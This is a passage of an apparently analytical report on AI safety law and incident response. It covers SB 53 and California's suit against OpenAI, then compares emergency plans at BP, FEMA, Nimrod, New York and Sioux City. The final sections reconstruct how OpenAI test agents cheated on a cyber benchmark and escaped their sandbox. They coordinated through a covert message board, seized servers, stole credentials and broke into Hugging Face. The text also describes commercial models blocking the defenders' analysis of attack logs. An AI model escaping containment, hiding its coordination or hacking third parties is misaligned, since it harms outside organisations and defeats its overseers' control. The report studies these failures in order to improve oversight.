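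Critics were unconvinced. Calvin said on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

The critics' case is plausible but unproven. When OpenAI could not be sure whether the model had High cyber capability, it assumed that it did, but it did not make the same cautious assumption about autonomy. Its tests and experts suggested that the model lacked autonomy, but the tests were substitutes for something OpenAI couldn't measure well, and it published its interpretation of the rule at the same time as it applied the rule. The framework also ties the disputed safeguards to large-scale use inside the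 company rather than to public release, but this probably doesn't help OpenAI much, because its own engineers would almost certainly have used a new coding model widely.

The good-faith exemption may not protect a company that fails to follow its framework. The exemption covers charges of making misleading statements, and failing to follow a framework is a separate violation.

California's attorney general could have resolved the dispute, but his office would not confirm or deny an investigation. By mid-November 2026, there was no public record of a fine under SB 53 for this release or any other.

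### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, using laws older than SB 53. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claimed that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. That law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case.

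The state bases much of its case on OpenAI's own assurances. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This approach avoids one problem with SB 53 because it can cover misleading statements in a blog post as well as in a framework.

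OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

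The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September and says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI had promised to provide information about the incident and its response. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. If these claims are accurate, even a state with subpoena powers has struggled to find out what the company did.

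The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could count misleading statements instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations. OpenAI could therefore face larger penalties for misdescribing its safeguards to many people than for breaking its framework.

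California also has a safety commitment from OpenAI that the company can't drop simply by publishing a new version of a policy. In October 2025, the attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure after securing concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

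### Separate legal and voluntary documents

In February, the Midas Project could treat the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. On 28 May, OpenAI introduced its Frontier Governance Framework to serve as that document. If OpenAI repeated the GPT-5.3-Codex release now, critics would have to show that the release broke a rule in the newer framework, which doesn't list safeguards for each tier or include the promise to halt development.

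The change therefore reduced what California can enforce as a breach of a framework, whatever OpenAI's reasons for it. A company can have ordinary reasons to write a separate legal document. California and the EU define risks differently from the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI (2025) had urged California to avoid duplicating what similar regimes already required. A single document covering both California and the EU fits that request. A company may also make more experimental promises in a voluntary policy if it can't be fined when one goes wrong.

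Anthropic separated its voluntary policy from its legal framework in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the policy it had already described as voluntary. The separation probably made little difference, because SB 53 lets a company weaken even its legal framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Some laws still apply to a promise after a company moves it into a voluntary document. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and laws on deception apply to any document, whatever its name. But to enforce these prohibitions, the state has to prove that the company misled people, which is harder than proving that it skipped a required step. OpenAI or Anthropic could remove this difference by adding a sentence to its legal framework in which it promises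 to follow the voluntary one as well.

### Who answers inside the company

Courts usually deal with a company as a whole, but particular people decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's framework gives that decision to the chief executive or a delegate, which should make it harder for everyone involved to claim that someone else was in charge. This helps outsiders only if they learn what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

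Some claimants have tried to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally responsible. The Lines complaint names him as a defendant, and so does a suit over ChatGPT that Florida filed in June 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). California named only OpenAI's foundation and its company.

A plan can also help people escape blame. The political scientist Christopher Hood described in *The Blame Game* (2011) how officials follow set procedures so that nobody can fault their judgement. An executive at an AI company could likewise point to the advisory group's favourable recommendation, while the group could say that it only gives advice. If a plan tells engineers to escalate "significant" anomalies without defining the word, managers can also later blame whoever was on duty for misjudging one. Written warnings, such as James Woodle's at Alyeska, offer some protection against this because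 they show who knew about a problem and when.

Such warnings reach regulators only if employees feel safe passing them on. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and the law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers can themselves sue over it. An employee who reports a concern internally is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors, which is a serious gap if a company hires contractors to test its models, because they may be the first to see a dangerous result. A product engineer who notices a skipped safety test is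 not covered either. California's general whistleblower law should still protect her if she reports a suspected breach of SB 53 to the authorities, but she would need to know that skipping the test might be illegal.

### When having a policy counts as compliance

Even a judge with full access to the records may give a company too much credit for its formal policies and procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found this in American employment law. Companies responded to vague bans on discrimination by creating equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Managers and lawyers came to see these as signs of compliance, and eventually judges did too, often without asking whether the offices and procedures worked.

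Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to such structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the worker bringing the case had little power, and when the legal theory required them to judge features of an organisation they could not observe directly.

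AI cases match one of these conditions well. A judge, like an auditor, can check whether an advisory group met far more easily than whether the tests it reviewed were any good. OpenAI similarly cited process in its answer to the Midas Project, saying that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its "full testing and governance process". But a state attorney general has far more power than a typical dismissed worker and can hire experts to test whether the safeguards work. The employment cases therefore suggest a risk for AI litigation, but they aren't enough to predict how judges will rule.

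Judges and regulators could instead be too strict. If a company pays heavily for every broken promise, its lawyers will remove the promises it might break. For example, a company that fears a fine for missing a one-hour escalation deadline can promise to escalate "promptly" instead, which leaves its staff without a useful target.

The larger the penalty for breaking a promise, the more reason a company has to keep its promises vague. Suppose a company thinks it has a 5% chance each year of breaking a precise promise. A $1 million fine adds an expected cost of $50,000 a year, which is trivial for a large developer. A $600 million fine would add $30 million, enough for its lawyers to care how the promise is worded. Fines under SB 53 are therefore too small to explain much vagueness by themselves, though fear of lawsuits and bad publicity could add to their effect. The vaguer safeguards in OpenAI's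 Governance Framework may reflect this incentive, but OpenAI also had to fit the document to two legal systems, which could explain the vagueness too.

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by writing the minimum requirements themselves, since a company can't soften a deadline or duty it didn't draft. OpenAI asked for something like this after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Developers would then have to monitor for such attacks whether or not their frameworks mentioned them.

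## How emergency plans performed in other industries

A law can require a company to write and follow a safety plan, but the plan may still fail in an emergency. AI companies have had too few serious incidents to show how often that happens. Oil companies, air forces, airports and city governments have had many more, and inquiries and disaster researchers have studied some of them closely. Four of the five cases below are about plans for responding to a disaster. The fifth, the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft, was meant to prevent one, so it is more like an AI company's safety framework than an incident-response plan.

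### BP's Gulf of Mexico plan and Deepwater Horizon

BP's June 2009 plan covered many wells, so BP planned for the most dangerous one, which it thought could release 250,000 barrels of oil a day. For Macondo, the Deepwater Horizon's well, it estimated a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. Two contractors would send skimmers, vessels that collect oil from the surface, with a combined capacity of about 492,000 barrels a day. The plan met federal rules. The U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011) concluded that, on paper and in ideal conditions, the skimmers alone should have been more than adequate.

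The rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, and oil flowed for 87 days. The well initially released about 60,000 barrels a day, far less than BP had planned for, but skimmers recovered only about 3% of the oil. At the initial flow rate, that is about 1,800 barrels a day, less than 0.5% of the capacity in BP's plan.

The capacity figure was misleading because regulators calculated it as 20% of what a skimmer could pump in 24 hours, without measuring how much oil there would be for it to pump. The U.S. Coast Guard called this method "highly inaccurate and unreliable". Responders also had to keep skimmers out of a five-mile safety zone around the crowded well site, where the oil was coming up.

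BP had also planned how to clean up spilled oil but not how to stop the flow, because the rules did not require a plan for that. Its only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes months, according to IADC's *BP's Role*. Engineers therefore had to design and build devices during the spill to capture oil at the source. These devices captured about 17% of the oil, while burning removed 5% and chemical dispersants broke up 8%.

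BP's plan did provide contracts with the two response companies. Responders praised the Incident Command System, a standard American way of dividing up roles in an emergency, which let them expand the organisation as the spill grew. But BP did not invent that system, and many Coast Guard staff in prominent posts had never seen BP's plan.

A Houston consultancy wrote BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, and the federal regulator approved it along with similar plans from four other oil companies. Each ran to more than 500 pages, and it is doubtful that anyone had read BP's closely. Four of the five plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and three gave a phone number for a scientist who had died in 2005, according to an account of a congressional hearing carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

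The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential inquiry, found that the response capacity in the industry's plans "did not exist". The skimmers existed, but BP had greatly overestimated what such equipment could do at sea, as Alyeska had before the Exxon Valdez spill.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought 270 experts to Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for an eight-day tabletop exercise that Sun Journal (2005) described as part of a $1 million project. They planned for the fictional Hurricane Pam, a slow-moving Category 3 storm that hit New Orleans and was too much for state and local agencies to handle alone. Their topics included search and rescue, medical supplies, and shelters with enough resources for 100 days, according to Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005). They estimated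 that 100,000 people in New Orleans would have no car.

These assumptions were sensible, but the planning was incomplete. Officials had been seeking federal money for the planning since 1999. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee that investigated Katrina, said FEMA then cut the funding, so planners dropped an evacuation exercise and simulated a milder storm than the levee-breaching one states had wanted. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) also reports her complaint that a follow-up session was delayed until July 2005.

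Hurricane Katrina struck the following month and flooded New Orleans. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands along the Gulf Coast went without essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina*.

State and local officials said that using ideas from Pam had reduced the harm. They may be right, though they were also defending their own performance. The Senate committee found that Pam and other exercises had put officials at every level of government on notice of what such a storm could do. That finding makes Pam look better as a forecast, but it also makes the response look worse, because officials had been warned.

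It is also unclear how far up the warning went. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA, told reporters he assumed his superiors at the Department of Homeland Security had received the report on Pam, but was almost sure it had not gone to the White House. The experts in Baton Rouge understood the problem well, but they depended on people who had not attended the exercise for much of what they needed to solve it.

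### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems drew one up with a Ministry of Defence project team for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

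On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry commissioned by the British government, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. His judgement is more convincing than most claims about what might have been, because the hazard was already present in the aircraft and the safety case existed to find it. Still, an investigator who already knows where a fire started can easily overrate how obvious the risk was.

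*Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) blames a culture of "paper safety" for the failure of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The document was long and obscure, it lacked input from the people who operated the aircraft, and auditors checked only the process. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of trying to confirm that there was none. An AI company could repeat the Nimrod mistake of relying on past safety if it treated the lack of disasters with its earlier models as evidence that a more capable one is safe.

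### New York's emergency operations centre

New York City planned to manage emergencies from a $13 million operations centre on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, with room for staff from as many as 68 agencies. The plan assumed the building would be usable in an emergency.

On 11 September 2001, staff evacuated New York City's emergency operations centre, its main facility for coordinating a response, after the attack on the Twin Towers. The building collapsed that afternoon. The disaster went beyond the city's worst-case plans, yet the response continued without interruption through the most intense phase, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Strength of a City*. Within 72 hours, officials had set up a substitute centre on Pier 92, on the Hudson River, according to the Center for Technology in Government, a research institute in Albany.

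The city was partly lucky that equipment was already at the pier. Rudolph Giuliani, the mayor at the time, later told the 9/11 Commission that the city had been preparing the pier for a biochemical attack drill on 12 September. But the equipment was there because the city regularly held drills. The plan helped very little through the centre the city had paid for, and much more through staff who had worked in one before and knew which agencies had to be present.

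The 9/11 Commission found, however, that the police and fire departments coordinated poorly on the day. Even an intact operations centre might not have solved this problem.

### Flight 232 at Sioux City

Emergency services around Sioux City, Iowa, held disaster drills every year, some of which simulated a jetliner crash. They had practiced for almost exactly that situation in 1987 and drilled again two weeks before the real crash, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sioux City Had Its Emergency Rescue Teams at Ready*.

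On 19 July 1989, part of the rear engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and cut the lines that powered the aircraft's controls. The crew kept the DC-10 in the air for about 45 minutes and reached the Sioux City runway, where the plane broke up and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

Within 45 minutes of the Sioux City air crash, rescuers had found about 40 critically injured people, treated them and taken them to hospital. Hildreth (1989), in *Disaster Planning Pays Off at Sioux City Air Crash*, attributes this speed to annual drills and a well-designed plan for controlling traffic and securing the area. Speed matters because badly injured people are more likely to survive if they reach a trauma centre within an hour.

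Luck also helped, because hundreds of rescue workers knew the aircraft was coming, and most crashes come without warning. The sources are also weaker than those for the Deepwater Horizon or Nimrod cases, because they are a trade magazine and newspapers rather than a detailed inquiry into the rescue. Still, crews who had never worked together probably could not have used the 45 minutes so well.

### What separated the better responses from the worse

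Planners did not need to predict the disaster accurately to respond well. New York's had not foreseen an attack like that of 11 September, but the city still responded well in many ways. BP prepared for a bigger spill than it got, and the experts at the Hurricane Pam exercise foresaw much of what happened in New Orleans. Mistakes about the response itself did more damage than mistakes about the disaster. BP overestimated its skimmers and had nothing else ready that could make up the shortfall. New York also misjudged its emergency operations building, but was able to replace it.

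Rehearsal helped most when it involved the people who would later respond. Sioux City's rescuers had practised together. In March 2010, a month before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Coast Guard held a large oil-spill exercise in New England. Only one senior official from the Department of Homeland Security took part, and she said the exercise was invaluable when the Gulf spill came. Other senior officials who became closely involved in the response were unfamiliar with how the government manages an oil spill.

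The federal government directs the response to a major oil spill, whereas in a hurricane it supports state and local governments, which remain in charge. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, many officials on the Gulf Coast knew only the hurricane arrangement, and some set up competing structures and tried to control operations. The federal government was also responsible for overseeing BP's attempts to close the well, but initially lacked the expertise. An AI company could face similar problems if two managers each believe they control a training run, or if the one who does control it doesn't know how to shut it down safely.

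Resources also have to exist and work in the conditions the plan describes. BP's skimmers could collect little oil at sea, whereas Pier 92 already had usable equipment. Preparation needs money too. After FEMA cut the funding for Pam, the exercise no longer included a simulated evacuation.

Five cases are too few to rank these factors. Sioux City had realistic drills, trained staff, ready equipment and advance warning, so nobody can say how the rescue would have gone with only some of them. The surgical-checklist studies compared many hospitals, but even they could not separate the effect of the checklist from that of training.

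### Why planning and improvisation need each other

People improvised in all four emergencies. The pilots of Flight 232 had no procedure for a DC-10 without working controls, so they steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines. On the ground, rescuers followed a plan they had practised many times.

Kendra and Wachtendorf, in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, call advance planning the "backbone" of disaster response and argue that creativity helps people adapt to what planners did not expect. They treat creativity as a process that organisations carry out, not just a talent that some people have. Staff who had to replace New York's operations centre already knew what such a centre was, but had to recreate it in a different place with whatever equipment they could find.

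Responders to the Gulf spill improvised on a huge scale, with uneven results. None of the local plans included a programme for hiring private boats, so responders copied one from Alaska. They contracted nearly 6,000 boats, far more than they could use at once, without first working out what jobs needed doing. Pay of $1,200 to $3,000 a day for the boat alone attracted pleasure craft and inexperienced crews as well as fishermen who knew the coast.

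The boats that towed fireproof barriers for burning oil offshore did well. The inland boats had the least consistent results. At first, coordinators in distant command posts sent them to patches of oil that had gone by the time the boats arrived, a problem the Coast Guard reduced by moving coordinators closer. Boats were generally more effective with close supervision and good communications, and the reviewers recommended choosing and training crews in advance.

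This suggests that planners can settle in advance what will matter in almost any emergency, such as who is in charge, how to reach people and where spare equipment is, and then leave staff free to decide how to respond. Planning every action would be futile, but relying on ingenuity alone can be very slow. Oil flowed into the Gulf for nearly three months while BP's engineers devised equipment that worked.

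### Limits of the comparison

Famous cases make emergency plans look less reliable than they are, because failures attract inquiries and successes mostly go unrecorded. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the American oil spill response system has dealt effectively with about 1,500 incidents a year since 1990. That is roughly 30,000 incidents by the time of Deepwater Horizon in 2010, and hardly any of them led to a national commission.

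The 30,000 successes do not show that plans work in a catastrophe either, because most of those spills were small. A plan can work for small spills every day for 20 years and still be unrealistic about the largest spill it covers. Success can even make an organisation less ready. Better prevention after 1990 led to fewer large offshore spills, so fewer people in the Coast Guard had experience of one. It also encouraged the belief that the Coast Guard could manage with fewer resources.

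There is also rarely a control group. Investigators can't compare New Orleans during Katrina with a similar city that hadn't held the Pam exercise, or the response to the crippled DC-10 with that of a city that hadn't held drills. They have to rely on judgement, and they already know the outcome. A flaw in a plan looks more important after a disaster has exposed it, while similar flaws in unused plans go unnoticed.

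Sioux City had about 45 minutes of warning and New Orleans had days, but an AI model can take many actions on a network before an engineer reads the first alert. Airport firefighters also know how a burning aircraft behaves, whereas an AI model may escape by a route nobody has planned for, such as the previously unknown software flaws that GPT-6 Astra exploited in tests.

AI companies have an advantage that BP lacked with a well a mile under the sea, because a company that still controls the computers running a model can switch them off. This advantage is greatest early in an incident, so fast detection and the authority to stop a run probably matter even more in AI than they did in these five cases. A plan that would be adequate for an oil spill, where a late decision means a delay of hours, could be far too slow for an AI incident.

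### When "lessons learned" are fantasies too

After a disaster, organisations usually publish a report on what they have learned. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that these reports are often "fantasy documents", a term he borrows from Lee Clarke. He says that authorities publish them to prove they have "done something", and that the reports generally do not address the disaster's real causes and solutions. It is hard to check whether anyone has learned from an extreme event, so people can mistake a report for evidence of learning.

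Even an organisation that sincerely tries to learn can draw the wrong lesson. In another article about Katrina, Birkland asks whether policymakers learned the "correct" lessons from the storm. Donahue and Tuohy argue in *Lessons We Don't Learn* that emergency services find it fairly easy to identify lessons but much harder to change what they do, so they repeat mistakes from one incident to the next.

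The Coast Guard's record suggests that recommendations made after one oil spill do not always prevent the same problems in the next. After a ship spilled oil in San Francisco Bay in 1996, reviewers made 35 recommendations, six of which might have helped in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf. After another spill in the bay in 2007, reviewers made 190 more, including one to invite local government staff to exercises. The Coast Guard also told its commanders to make every effort to involve local governments in planning, but the lack of local involvement was again a serious problem in 2010. The Deepwater Horizon review that lists these failures is also a "lessons learned" report, so it deserves the same suspicion as other reports of this kind.

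Organisations do sometimes learn from disasters, so Birkland's argument has limits. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990 after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the Coast Guard credits measures under the Act with reducing offshore spills. The boat programme in the Gulf came from Alaska, where people had learned to use local crews. Scholars Strategy Network (2013), in a summary of Birkland's work, says real learning is possible if people design investigations to avoid the predictable pitfalls.

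A Coast Guard report on a 2002 exercise described a sound way to check whether an organisation has fixed the problems an exercise reveals. The organisation should turn each lesson into a change in its plans, then test that change in a later exercise. An AI company that publishes a report after an incident could do the same by simulating the incident a few months later and publishing the results.

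| Case | What the plan assumed | What happened | What the plan contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Skimmers could handle 492,000 barrels a day | Skimmers recovered about 3% of a smaller spill than BP had planned for | Contracts with response companies, but no tested way to stop the flow quickly |
| Hurricane Pam and Katrina, 2004–2005 | A major storm would overwhelm local agencies | Over 1,500 deaths and almost a week without essentials for many | A good warning and some useful ideas, but an unfinished plan |
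| Nimrod, 2006 | An aircraft with 30 years of service was safe | A mid-air fire killed 14 people | False assurance |
| New York, 2001 | The operations centre would survive | The building collapsed, and a substitute opened within 72 hours | Experienced staff, and equipment prepared for a drill |
| Flight 232, 1989 | A jetliner might crash at or near the airport | 184 of 296 people survived | Practised teams that got the critically injured to hospital within 45 minutes |

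## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident set against OpenAI's plan

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself using software tools. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack, and they broke in while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack a real company. Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

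The break-in began about six weeks after OpenAI published the summary of its incident-response plan, so the company's conduct can be compared with the plan stage by stage. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, mainly its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August. The company has an interest in making itself look good, but it also admitted several things that reflect badly on it.

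| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting by staff to security incident | About 26 May to 5 July | About 40 days |
| Alert traced to ExploitGym to security incident | 27 June to 5 July | 8 days |
| Same alert to start of break-in | 27 June to 11 July | 14 days |
| Security incident to restart of cyber tests | 5 to 7 July | 2 days |
| Restart to start of break-in | 7 to 11 July | 4 days |
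| Start of break-in to OpenAI's next alert | 11 to 19 July | 8 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI finding the link | 16 to 20 July | 4 days |
| Finding the link to public disclosure | 20 to 21 July | 1 day |
| Finding the link to last recorded shutdown | 20 to 29 July | 9 days |
| Public disclosure to full report | 21 July to 26 August | 36 days |

OpenAI told the public quickly once it knew its agents had harmed another company. It delayed far longer in May and June, when it could still have prevented the harm by stopping the agents.

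### Late May: staff notice the agents

OpenAI's agents could not normally reach the internet, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal server. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Others replied, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.

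Employee reports are one of the plan's ways of detecting problems. Employees did see this one, but OpenAI has not said whether they told anyone outside their team. That same week, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework said that its models ran "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning in closed environments that limit outgoing traffic. This was a fair description of the design, but agents had already got around the restrictions.

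The delay also affected the models. Training rewards a model for whatever succeeds, and the research model behind most of the later attack was in training while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs that produced this model. The company thinks training reinforced improvising such channels, which probably made the agents more likely to think of the message board in July. If staff had acted in May, they might have changed how the model behaved as well as what it could reach.

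### 27 June: an alert with an innocent explanation

On Saturday 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the package server, a security-monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

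OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but two seem plausible. Models are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym, so suspicious traffic from a run can look like the test working as intended. Staff had probably also grown used to agents cheating, and after many harmless cases, one more would not have seemed like an emergency. OpenAI describes cheating as a constant problem in training and says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has observed.

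The published summary of OpenAI's plan gives no severity levels and doesn't specify who may stop a run, so by that summary the responders may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI reports that on-call staff "advised" against stopping, so it is unclear who made the decision or whether anyone senior considered it. The agents kept control of the server for another week.

This alert is more awkward for OpenAI than the sighting in May. The technical report shows that people responding to the alert also found the message board, eight days before OpenAI opened a security incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the shorter account OpenAI published the same day as the technical report, omits the alert from its timeline of 16 events. It says that an internal team saw the message board in late May, but that the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July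 incident. Someone who read only that account would conclude that researchers knew something and the security staff did not.

### 5 to 7 July: a quick repair and a quick restart

The agents then sent the package server so much traffic that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They opened a security incident, and within hours they had taken the server offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a replacement running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software.

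This was a good response by the standards of an ordinary intrusion. But OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. METR wrote its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research, an organisation that works on controlling AI models that might misbehave. According to the report, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the new experiments, some of which ran for several days. The first agents METR studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board before the end of that day.

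OpenAI's plan calls for finding an incident's root cause. The responders found one cause, a flaw that let agents become administrators, and fixed it. They did not find out why agents from separate test runs were working together, or what else those agents might try. Replacing the server wiped the message board, but only as a side effect.

Fixing the vulnerability and changing the passwords usually keeps criminals out of a server, but this intrusion came from OpenAI's own test runs, and the company started thousands more of them. The published summary has no rule about when a suspended activity may resume. OpenAI has since promised to add one.

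### Hugging Face's weekend

The break-in started early on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They took private code and many credentials.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company caught the agents with help from a language model that sorts its daily security alerts. A pattern across several alerts exposed the intrusion. The company closed the holes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published an account three days later, before it knew who was responsible. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

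After the incident, Hugging Face said it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that the first serious signals took longer to reach anyone that weekend.

Some of the containment may have been luck. METR found that many of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven it identified as the main coordinators of the attack. It suspects that some outside process killed them, but does not know which. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so this was probably not a deliberate response. The agents were already much less active by the time Hugging Face locked out those that remained.

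### Commercial models refuse to help

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, later revised to about 17,600 according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. To analyze them quickly, Hugging Face staff submitted real attack commands in bulk to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

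Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company finished the work in hours and says it would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals, or which providers' models refused.

The software developer Simon Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. But it is only one case, and Hugging Face found a substitute. Hugging Face also said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. The filters are there for a good reason, since a criminal could paste in the same commands and claim to be a victim.

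The problem can still be serious for a victim with fewer computers and engineers than Hugging Face. Even METR's researchers, whom OpenAI had invited to its offices to study the attack, ran into OpenAI's cyber filters until the company gave them a version without them. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders, but only after discovering its own part in the attack. Hugging Face advises organisations to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model that they can run on their own machines. Any organisation could add this to its response plan at little cost, much as oil companies sign contracts with clean-up firms in advance.

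### 17 to 21 July: OpenAI finds its own agents

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package server. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control over a group of OpenAI's machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. These actions show how much agents can do while people investigate, although OpenAI says they played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

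Some of the agents active that day ran a different internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. They regained administrator rights over the package server with keys that earlier agents had stolen on 13 July and left where others could read them. An alert on 13 July might have prevented this.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, but the date they found it is not public, so it is unclear whether the two companies could have traced the break-in to OpenAI on 17 July. OpenAI had asked that day whether it was a victim, not whether it was the culprit.

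OpenAI took longer to shut down the agents than to identify them. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym completely and at first cut off all outgoing network access from its research test environments. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more little-used saved version from the same family.

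The day before that last shutdown, OpenAI (2026) had said publicly that it had deactivated the research prototype and restricted access to it. That may have been true of the prototype itself, but finding another version in use suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete list of the copies it was running, which it needed to contain the model.

### Disclosure under pressure

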